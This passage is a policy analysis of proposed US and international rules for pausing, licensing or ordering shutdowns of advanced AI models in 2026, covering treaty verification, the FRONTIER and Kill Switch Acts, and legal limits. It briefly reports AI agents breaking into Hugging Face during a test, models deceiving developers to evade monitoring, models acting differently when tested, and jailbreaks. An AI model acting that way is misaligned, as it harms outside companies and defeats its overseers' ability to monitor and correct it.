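| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Congress | New laws, one of which expressly lifts it | Subpoenas and inspections |
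| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Unstated | Does not arise | Asks for tools to be developed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence for good, advanced AI for a time | Congress, then a new agency | The agency's rules for the pause, repeal for the ban | Monitoring by the agency |
| Local measures, November 2026 | Some data-centre construction | Local voters | An expiry date, a new vote or a change in local law | Local permits |

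### How to catch a secret project

A government could sign a treaty, close its public projects and continue in secret. Scher and colleagues propose to detect this mainly by tracking chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia model, and move them to declared sites. Each country would update its register of locations and serial numbers every 90 days. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips.

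The register would be least reliable for chips that companies bought before the treaty. A state could leave some off its list, and its own officials would be responsible for finding them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could detect sites with 10,000 or more chips by their buildings and power use, but are unsure whether the agencies could detect sites with 1,000.

The importance of a hidden cluster depends on how much computation it could perform. By one estimate, 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. The table extends this calculation to larger clusters, generously assuming that they run just as efficiently.

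| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 operations (treaty limit) | Time to 10^26 operations (FRONTIER Act threshold) | Could others find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | With difficulty |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Almost certainly |

A state with 1,000 hidden chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, could therefore break the treaty's limit in under two weeks. It would need years to match a large frontier model, so the register would work best against the largest projects. But if its scientists secretly kept improving algorithms at the old rate for two years, a job that would have taken 3.2 years would then take about four months.

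Inspectors could look for undeclared chips through challenge inspections, in which one country demands the inspection of a site in another. Article III of the draft lets the executive council approve these inspections but requires it to decide by consensus, so unless another article overrides this, the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this risk by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing.

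Operators of declared data centres could use permitted chips for forbidden work. To detect this, monitors would use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so limiting chips to slow connections would make large-scale training impractical. This safeguard would fail if developers found ways to train over slow connections, or if existing models became good enough to do forbidden research while apparently serving customers. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites, where a cheating government would probably put its project.

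People are in one respect harder to hide than chips, because they can report what they know. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Inspectors could interview them, and the treaty would provide protected channels and incentives for informants. One engineer could expose a site that satellites had missed. But a state could recruit a small, loyal team and threaten the families of anyone who spoke. An informant might also lie, or report honest research that merely looked suspicious. Even a credible tip would therefore need an inspection to confirm it, and if the accused state can block the inspection, the informant will have taken a risk with little effect.

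All these methods are better at detecting a violation than at stopping one. Under the draft, countries would first try diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. That wording seems broad enough to allow sabotage or an attack, which could start the kind of conflict the treaty is partly meant to prevent.

### Would a halt hand the lead to a rival?

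The most common objection to a halt is that reckless countries would carry on after careful ones stopped. Scher and colleagues accept that this applies to a unilateral American pause, which they think might gain only six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Companies face the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI leaders that a slowdown may be necessary but that no lab can risk going first. According to CBS News, the belief that America must outpace China has kept the White House supportive of rapid development. Trump has said that China "could not be happier" about opposition to new data centres.

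One reply is to make the halt conditional. According to the findings in Sanders's data-centre bill, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did too. But conditional promises commit people to little when nobody expects the condition to be met. They become valuable only if someone can check what the others are doing, and the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked for such checks.

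Another reply is that winning may be worth less than it seems. Suppose a government believes that pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped would be worth *V*, but would carry a probability *q* of a disaster that costs it *L*. It should prefer to stop too when

*q* × *L* > *V*

With invented values of $1 trillion for the lead and $20 trillion for the disaster, stopping is better when *q* is above 5 percent. A government that puts *q* at 1 percent will want to cheat, and only a high chance of detection and punishment will deter it. One that puts *q* at 10 percent will want to stop if its rival does too. If the rival continues, the worried government still faces much of the danger and may decide to race in the hope of being more careful. Verification would help most when both governments are worried, since each needs only reassurance that the other has stopped. It is much less clear that either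 Washington or Beijing is that worried, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither was.

A country could also try to keep its lead during a halt by denying its rivals AI hardware. Sanders's data-centre bill would ban exports of computing equipment for AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban would slow a rival only if the rival couldn't make its own chips and the government were willing to enforce it. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe, although none had shipped by then. A government that licenses exports on that scale would struggle to argue that a pause would give China the lead.

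The rivalry objection is strong against a long halt by one country and weaker against a short one. It barely applies to a verified halt by all the leading countries, although nobody has yet shown that such a halt is possible.

### Who says it is over?

An exit condition based on scientific consensus depends on judgment, because someone has to decide who counts as a scientist and how much dissent is acceptable. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Opinions that far apart may never converge. The most convincing evidence that a superintelligence is safe would also come from building one, which the halt would prohibit. Researchers could test smaller systems during the halt, but sceptics could always say that the results might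 not carry over.

The same vagueness makes the condition easy to manipulate. A government that wanted to resume could appoint a friendly panel and call its report a consensus. Many of the best-informed experts also work for companies that would profit from a restart, and excluding them would lose much of the expertise. Consensus would be harder to fake if the law specified in advance the panel's members or how to choose them, listed the tests a system must pass, and required the panel to publish dissents.

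Public buy-in is easier to measure, since a government can hold a referendum. Companies might win one by outspending their opponents, but the November votes offer some reassurance. Campaigners quoted by Mother Jones estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, and the companies still lost almost everywhere. That estimate comes from one side. Voters also know more about their electricity bills than about AI safety, so advertising might sway them more on AI safety.

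A fixed end date is hard to manipulate, but the halt then ends regardless of the facts. If the 2023 pause had run for exactly six months, it would have ended in September whether or not researchers had learned anything. A legislature can require a fresh vote to continue the halt, as Cambridge's council did when it added three months, but a distracted or deadlocked legislature may then let the halt lapse. If the law keeps the halt in force until legislators vote to end it, as in Sanders's data-centre bill, the same deadlock could prolong it indefinitely. The choice of default should depend on whether ending the halt too early or too late would be harder to undo.

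The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would end when an agency had written its rules. A president could therefore end it within weeks by appointing an agency head who wrote weak rules, or prolong it for years by leaving the agency unfinished.

### The gain-of-function pause

The United States has tried a halt that would end when officials finished a policy. It applied to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, often to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10 of them,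 partly because researchers complained that the definition covered useful public-health work.

The halt was to last until the government adopted a new policy. A federal advisory board held public meetings, commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, and made its recommendations in May 2016. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the policy in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the halt the same day, more than three years after it began. Issuing the policy met the condition for ending the halt, which did not require anyone to show that the experiments had become safer.

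Under the new policy, a department committee reviewed proposed experiments that were likely to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. It had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method. This replaced the halt with case-by-case approval, but only for research that the department funded, so private laboratories could do the same work without its approval.

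Critics also disliked the secrecy. In 2019 the journal Science revealed that the committee had approved two bird-flu projects without announcing it publicly. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University protested in the Washington Post that the public could not see the committee's reasoning or the names of its members. Officials replied that grant proposals contained confidential information, which is a fair reason to withhold some details of an experiment but a poor one to withhold the reviewers' names.

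The committee reviewed only the projects that funding agencies sent it, and in its first five years they sent three. Some critics thought the NIH, which wanted the research done, should not decide which proposals were dangerous enough to need review. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the policy did not make clear how likely a project had to be to create a dangerous virus before it needed review. If a pause on advanced AI ended with a similarly loose rule, most models could be deployed without review.

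The dispute continued after the pause ended. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again until his science office had written another policy. The office missed its 120-day deadline.

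## How would licensing and emergency orders work?

When the gain-of-function pause ended in 2017, case-by-case approval replaced it. Licensing would apply a similar check to AI models, so a company could not release one until an official agreed. Under an emergency-order law, a company could release any model unless an official found it dangerous. If officials do nothing, perhaps because they are unsure or short of staff, licensing blocks the release and an emergency-order law allows it.

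### Licensing proposals since 2023

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an AI licensing agency in May 2023, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Democrat Richard Blumenthal and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley. That September the two senators published a short framework for such an agency. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The framework did not explain how the body would decide a disputed application.

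In December 2024 five senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney, introduced a fuller plan. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have reviewed models before deployment if their training took more than 10^26 operations and they were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology. Its oversight would have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. That list would have made it hard for an official to block a model over its political opinions, but it also left out the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. The office's head would have needed Senate confirmation and experience in national security. Romney was about to retire, and the bill expired with that Congress about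 two weeks later.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would make developers join a Department of Energy testing programme before they could deploy. A company that handed over its model and answered every question could apparently still release the model after a bad result, at least until Congress adopted the permanent rules that the department was supposed to propose.

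On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed licensing AI companies as well as their models. Her National AI Charter Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), is a framework rather than an introduced bill, and it borrows from the oversight of national banks. Any AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress. A new National AI Charter Authority would decide whether to charter smaller companies, and every charter would need to be approved again after ten years. High-risk systems would also have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release.

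Refusing a charter could close a whole company, whereas refusing a licence only keeps one product off the market. Congress would decide on charters for the largest companies, so a deadlock could amount to a refusal, and members could trade their votes for favours unrelated to safety. Jayapal's framework would also require chartered companies to bargain with unions, stay out of search and social media, and choose between owning AI systems and owning AI infrastructure. These may be good policies, but they would give officials reasons other than safety to refuse a charter. The framework does not yet define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter.

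### One application, from submission to decision

Suppose Romney's office existed and a company wanted to publish the weights of a model that was unusually good at biology. The office would learn about the company early, because the bill counted anyone who took steps to begin a large enough training run as a developer. The company would report to the office under procedures the office had set. Before release, the model would go through an evaluation the office had designed and then a pre-deployment review.

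The model might refuse to help with pathogens, but anyone with the weights might be able to strip out the refusals in an afternoon. The office could choose something between full approval and a ban if it followed a framework that Romney and three colleagues published in April 2024. They proposed tiers of licence, ranging from open publication for low-risk models to release only to vetted customers for riskier ones. The company might therefore be allowed to offer the model on its own servers but not to publish the weights.

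A company that disputed the decision would need a way to appeal. Drug law, which Amodei has used as a comparison, has a complete procedure. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the applicant has to show that a drug is safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 180 days to approve the application or offer a hearing. After a refusal, the company can go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Few companies go to court. The FDA usually sends a letter listing the defects, and the company fixes them and applies again. Until 2025, the agency kept most of those letters confidential.

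A drug company can tolerate this timetable because patents protect a drug for years. An AI model may be out of date within months, so a 180-day review could cost its developer nearly as much as a refusal. An AI licensing law would need a shorter deadline and a rule for what happens when the office misses it. If a missed deadline counted as approval, an understaffed office would let dangerous models through, but if it counted as refusal, officials could block a model without giving a reason.

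### How a FRONTIER Act order would begin

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill does not require a licence for models. Section 8 of the text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use. An order could cover only certain customers or uses, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing.

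The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that is still far off. A model that might help someone release a pathogen in two years' time arguably poses a risk today, so a Secretary who wanted to act early could argue that the definition is met. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, since the word would otherwise add very little.

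The bill would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to warn the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a warning.

A provisional order comes first and needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must first let the company respond and fix the problem, unless he explains in writing that the danger is too urgent to wait. Even then, the company must get a chance to fix it promptly afterwards. The order must describe the dangerous conduct "with reasonable particularity", set a timetable for compliance, and state what would end the restrictions. It must also describe any repair that would remove the danger. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic set no conditions for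 lifting the controls, as far as public reports show.

For a final order, the Secretary must also make a written finding that sets out the facts and his main reasons. He must attach a technical assessment if his department has published methods for judging the risk in question. This condition creates a bad incentive, because he can avoid the assessment by never publishing any methods. He must also consult an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom he appoints and can overrule.

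### The hearing and the deadlines

A company has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, so the process can take up to 40 days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | The company asks for a hearing |
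| 40 | The Secretary decides |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The deadlines put pressure on the government. The Secretary cannot issue a final order until he has ruled on the company's application, so if he delays beyond day 45, the provisional order lapses and the model can return. A company can shorten the process by applying on the first day, because the provisional order ends seven days after that ruling. The Secretary also cannot issue another provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

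At the hearing, the Secretary would have to give the company all the information he relied on. This requirement has no exception for classified material, so he might have to choose between sharing an intelligence report with the company and not relying on it. Anthropic, by contrast, said in June that it had received only verbal evidence.

The burden of proof is on the government, but it is light. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* states that the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order". The bill requires "adequate evidence" but does not define the term. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts applied that meaning, the Secretary could win without showing that a catastrophe was more likely than not, or even close to it.

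That may be the right standard for a danger to many lives, but it is a problem that the Secretary, or a hearing officer he appoints, would decide whether the Secretary's own order was sound. The bill does not expressly forbid him to issue a final order when the evidence goes against him, although a court could overturn the order.

### How an order would end, and who could see it

The Secretary must lift an order when the company meets the order's conditions, or when the development or use would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A company can apply to have an order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Unless it is lifted, a final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

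The public would see only some of these documents. Provisional orders and refusals to lift an order could stay unpublished, and the bill sets no deadline for publishing final orders. The Secretary would have to justify any redactions. But four congressional committees would get a copy of each order, any technical assessment, notice within seven days when an order ended or a court suspended it, and a report every six months.

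A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit. The model would stay off in the meantime unless the court ruled otherwise. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law, and the loser could appeal. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

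Except for constitutional claims, this review would begin only after a final order. A Secretary could therefore shut down a model for 45 days and let the provisional order lapse without facing ordinary judicial review. Lutnick's controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13, so both would have fitted within that period. Under the bill, Anthropic would have received written reasons and a hearing, but it might still have been unable to challenge the order in court.

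### The exclusive route and its gaps

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to Section 8. An order that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. The rule is an obvious response to the June letter, which used export law to deal with a jailbreak.

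However, the clause covers only actions taken wholly or substantially on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick reportedly cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. A future Secretary could give the same reason, deny relying on catastrophic risk, and send another export letter with no hearing or end date. An official with a weaker safety case would therefore face fewer restrictions, because the clause that makes section 8 exclusive doesn't cover dangers too small for section 8.

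Informal requests are another difficulty. The clause applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include a phone call asking a company to delay. But making a request unenforceable achieves little, because it wasn't being enforced anyway. A company could ask a court to declare the request unlawful, but a company that complied out of fear of the government would probably be afraid to sue too.

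### Trahan's revision

The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action as of early September. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to add language on containing models and vote on the bill in September (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that by mid-September Obernolte hoped only for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December as part of a larger package.

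On 19 November, after the Democrats won both houses, Trahan published a summary of a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor", and that no bill text had appeared a week later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Neither account mentions a change to emergency orders.

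The federal floor could still affect who can refuse deployment. The July text would stop states from requiring developers to get approval for a release on catastrophic-risk grounds. If Trahan's version preserved stricter state laws, California might be able to create its own licence. A company could then face a federal emergency power and several state licensing offices, and the strictest large state might in practice set the rule for the whole country.

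### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a developer $20 million a day. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its current term ends.

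*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face breach and the shutdown of Anthropic's models. The bill might not have covered either. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and a system only if its operator offers it to others. The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old when the June letter arrived, so it could have met that threshold only if "system" meant Anthropic's whole line of Claude models.

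It makes sense to exclude testing because red-teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws, provoke bad behaviour on purpose. If every successful attack counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to test less. But the exclusion could cover only behaviour that stays inside the test. If an agent attacks an outside company, that company suffers the same harm whatever the developer intended.

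The revenue test is harder to defend as a safety measure, because a model can be most dangerous in the weeks after release, before anyone has found its weaknesses. The test also means the bill could hardly ever prevent a first deployment. The bill would mostly let the government switch off a commercially successful product after something has gone wrong, which is useful but much narrower than the bill's name suggests.

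Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll does not show that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to have that power.

### Asking a judge first

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would give a court the final decision on blocking a model's release or use. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, links the bill to a framework that Anthropic published in June. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The thresholds for casualties and damage would be much the same as in the FRONTIER Act. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal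 judge in Washington to halt the model.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in whether a model stays available during a dispute. Under the Act, the model is shut off while the company argues to restore it, so delay hurts the company. Under Anthropic's draft, the model apparently stays on until the government persuades a judge to shut it off, which leaves possible victims exposed in the meantime.

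Going to a judge need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and in an emergency they can do so before hearing from the other side. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. Court papers are public by default, though a judge can seal them. The bigger concern is that few judges have the expertise to assess a claim about how a model behaves under attack, so they might defer to the government or refuse to act on evidence that would have convinced an engineer.

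Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, because it lost two products to a letter that no judge had reviewed. The draft also fits poorly with Amodei's comparison of AI models to drugs and aeroplanes. A drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it, but under Anthropic's draft the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous. The draft would still put checks on companies through tests and outside evaluators, who would report an imminent danger within 72 hours, but it is much closer to an emergency power than to a licence.

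Most Senate proposals would not give the government power to block a particular model. Crowell & Moring describe a plan by Senator Mark Warner for testing and verification led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and one by Senator Maria Cantwell for prompt reporting of incidents such as the failure of a critical safeguard. The Sanders-Casar ban, which reached the Senate in September, goes much further. The model reviews that would follow its pause would probably amount to licensing.

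| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Burden of proof | Time limit | Publicity | Court review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Deploying a model above a computing threshold | Developer must take part in testing | Until the developer complies | Testing partly classified | Ordinary administrative law | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
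| National AI Charter Act | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for others | Operating as an AI company, or releasing a high-risk system | Developer must demonstrate safety | Ten-year charters | Depends on the eventual bill | Depends on the eventual bill | Framework only |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary, with "adequate evidence" | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Final orders but not provisional ones | D.C. federal courts, after a final order | In House committees, with a revision under way |
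| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Serious incident outside structured testing | None given in its sponsors' summary | None given in its sponsors' summary | None given in its sponsors' summary | None given in its sponsors' summary | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk above set harm thresholds | Commerce Department | For the judge to set | Court papers, unless sealed | A judge decides from the start | Private draft |

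### Can tests show that a model is safe?

Licensing depends on tests, and no test can prove that a model is safe. If each attack on a model's safeguards independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 3/*n*. So after 10,000 failed attacks, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar attacks would succeed. If the public then makes a million such attempts, as many as 300 could work.

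Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes real attackers try the same kinds of things as the testers. Before Fable 5's release, testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Amazon's researchers found a narrower one within days. A capable model might also behave better when it detects signs of a test. The FRONTIER Act addresses this sort of problem by requiring companies to report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

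Supporters of licensing can reply that other regulators approve products without certainty. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. People generally concluded that regulators should keep monitoring drugs after approval, not that drug trials were pointless. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors likewise assess whether a developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. They don't have to certify that the model is safe. But they would have to estimate the benefits too, and may be no better at that than anyone else.

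Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this system of private auditors, argues that competing auditors can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite the law. Developers would choose their own auditors and might look for a lenient one, but the government could revoke an auditor's licence if the models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, which would discourage leniency. The bill weakens this deterrent by protecting auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, though it also requires an annual report to Congress on whether they remain independent.

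Tests are still much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a model gives testers working instructions for a weapon, officials have clear evidence of danger, but if it doesn't, the testers may have asked the wrong questions. A government can issue an emergency order because a model failed a test, but to grant a licence it has to rely on passed tests, which are less conclusive. This favours emergency orders over licences for models that a developer can withdraw, provided that somebody has a duty to test them.

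### Does approval protect incumbents?

A licensing process burdens a large company less than a start-up. Suppose a start-up has enough money to operate for 12 months. A 90-day review takes a quarter of that time, while an established competitor can keep selling its previous model. The competitor also has lawyers who know the agency, and perhaps former colleagues who work there. When Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, some critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out.

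The usual way to avoid shutting out newcomers is to exempt small companies. Romney's bill declared that new rules should "not bar new entrants". Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers in the highest tier of revenue and spending would need a permanent outside auditor. Jayapal's framework would be strictest for the biggest companies, which would need approval from Congress. But even the smallest company would need a charter before it could operate, which might still discourage newcomers.

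Exemptions are also risky because danger doesn't depend on a company's size. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by letting officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms kept cutting the necessary computation by two-thirds a year, as MIRI's researchers assumed, a model that now takes 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold, would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A start-up could then build it without reaching the threshold, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it. Romney's bill handled this better because it would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do.

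Informal approval may not help newcomers either. In June, OpenAI could negotiate its release with the White House and Lutnick, but a start-up unknown in Washington might have waited much longer. With published rules and a deadline, it would at least know what to submit and when to expect an answer. The objection that licensing favours incumbents is therefore a good reason to keep licensing narrow and quick, but not to prefer informal approval.

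### Do emergency orders come too late?

Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, makes a similar criticism, noting that three of the four kinds of incident companies would have to report need not involve any harm. The government might learn that a model had escaped its developer's control and still be unable to stop it, because the escape did not threaten enough lives or property.

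The Hugging Face breach is a hard case. The bill covers cyberattacks that an AI carries out on its own, but only if the harm exceeds its thresholds. Baker Botts notes that no incident reported by the leading laboratories has caused losses on that scale. A Secretary could argue that agents able to break into one company might break into a hospital network next, but it is less clear that this would count as adequate evidence of a catastrophe.

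The law concerns risks, so the Secretary does not have to wait for a disaster. The loose definition of "imminent" also leaves room to act early, especially if courts read "present" literally. But a power that works only when officials stretch its wording is unreliable, because a cautious Secretary may wait too long and an aggressive one may use the same ambiguity against a model that poses little danger.

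Giving officials milder powers would be better than lowering the threshold for shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act already gives developers 21 days to respond to certain auditors' reports and say what they have done or intend to do. Congress could let officials order a specific repair when an auditor finds a serious weakness, and reserve suspension for graver dangers. Lieu's bill similarly starts with a slowdown. A wrongful order to fix a filter harms users far less than a wrongful shutdown, so officials could reasonably issue one on weaker evidence.

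An emergency order cannot recall published weights, because it binds only the developer and anyone who knowingly helps the developer break it, not the thousands of people who have already downloaded copies. A kill switch would not work on those copies either, since they run on other people's computers. Advance approval is the only one of these powers that could prevent the harm. Congress could require approval only for publishing the weights of the most capable models, and rely on emergency orders for models that stay on a developer's servers. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing weights can count as a substantial modification, for which the developer must issue a new report on the model's risks, but no official has to approve the release.

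## What legal limits apply to a refusal?

Suppose a company is about to offer a new model online and publish its weights. The Commerce Secretary sends a letter forbidding both because he thinks the model could help someone make a pathogen. He gives no evidence, sets no end date and does not say what would change his mind, and the company sues.

An American judge reviewing an order that blocks deployment would ask whether Congress gave the Secretary the power to issue it, whether it restricts speech, whether the company had a fair chance to reply, and whether the evidence supports it. No American court appears to have ruled on such an order, so both sides would argue from cases about power plants, film censorship and encryption.

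### Authority from Congress

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court has become stricter about vague grants of power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on a statute that let it choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, which it took to include shifting production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court held that a plan able to restructure the national energy market needed clear authorisation from Congress, which the agency did not have.

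In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, rather than accept an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable. They may still consider how careful and consistent the agency's reading has been.

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that these decisions leave no agency able to approve or block AI models generally. Both want the government to be able to stop dangerous models, and Scher co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, so this conclusion goes against their own policy goal. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in aircraft, but neither could block a general-purpose model. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a power over the whole field is hard to call minor.

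Mark and Scher also doubt that the Defense Production Act would help. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order on AI, and nobody challenged him in court before Trump revoked the order. But Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and using it to keep a product off the market would nearly reverse that purpose.

The Secretary might reply that he is restricting one model, not an industry. That reply would help him much more if he relied on a narrow statute that fits the case than if his reading of the statute let him stop any model he disliked.

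He would most likely rely on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Lutnick used against Anthropic. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet restricted every foreign national. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, earlier letters of this kind dealt with specific trading partners.

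It is also disputed whether letting a foreigner use a model is an export. The deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

The department could answer that customers can copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because people can also work backwards from object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) to the source code that programmers wrote. Yet the regulations do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. A court might still treat models differently from object code if distillation proved much easier than recovering source code.

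Publishing weights for anyone in the world to download looks more like an ordinary export. But the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, so the company could argue that publishing the weights would exempt them.

### Is a model speech?

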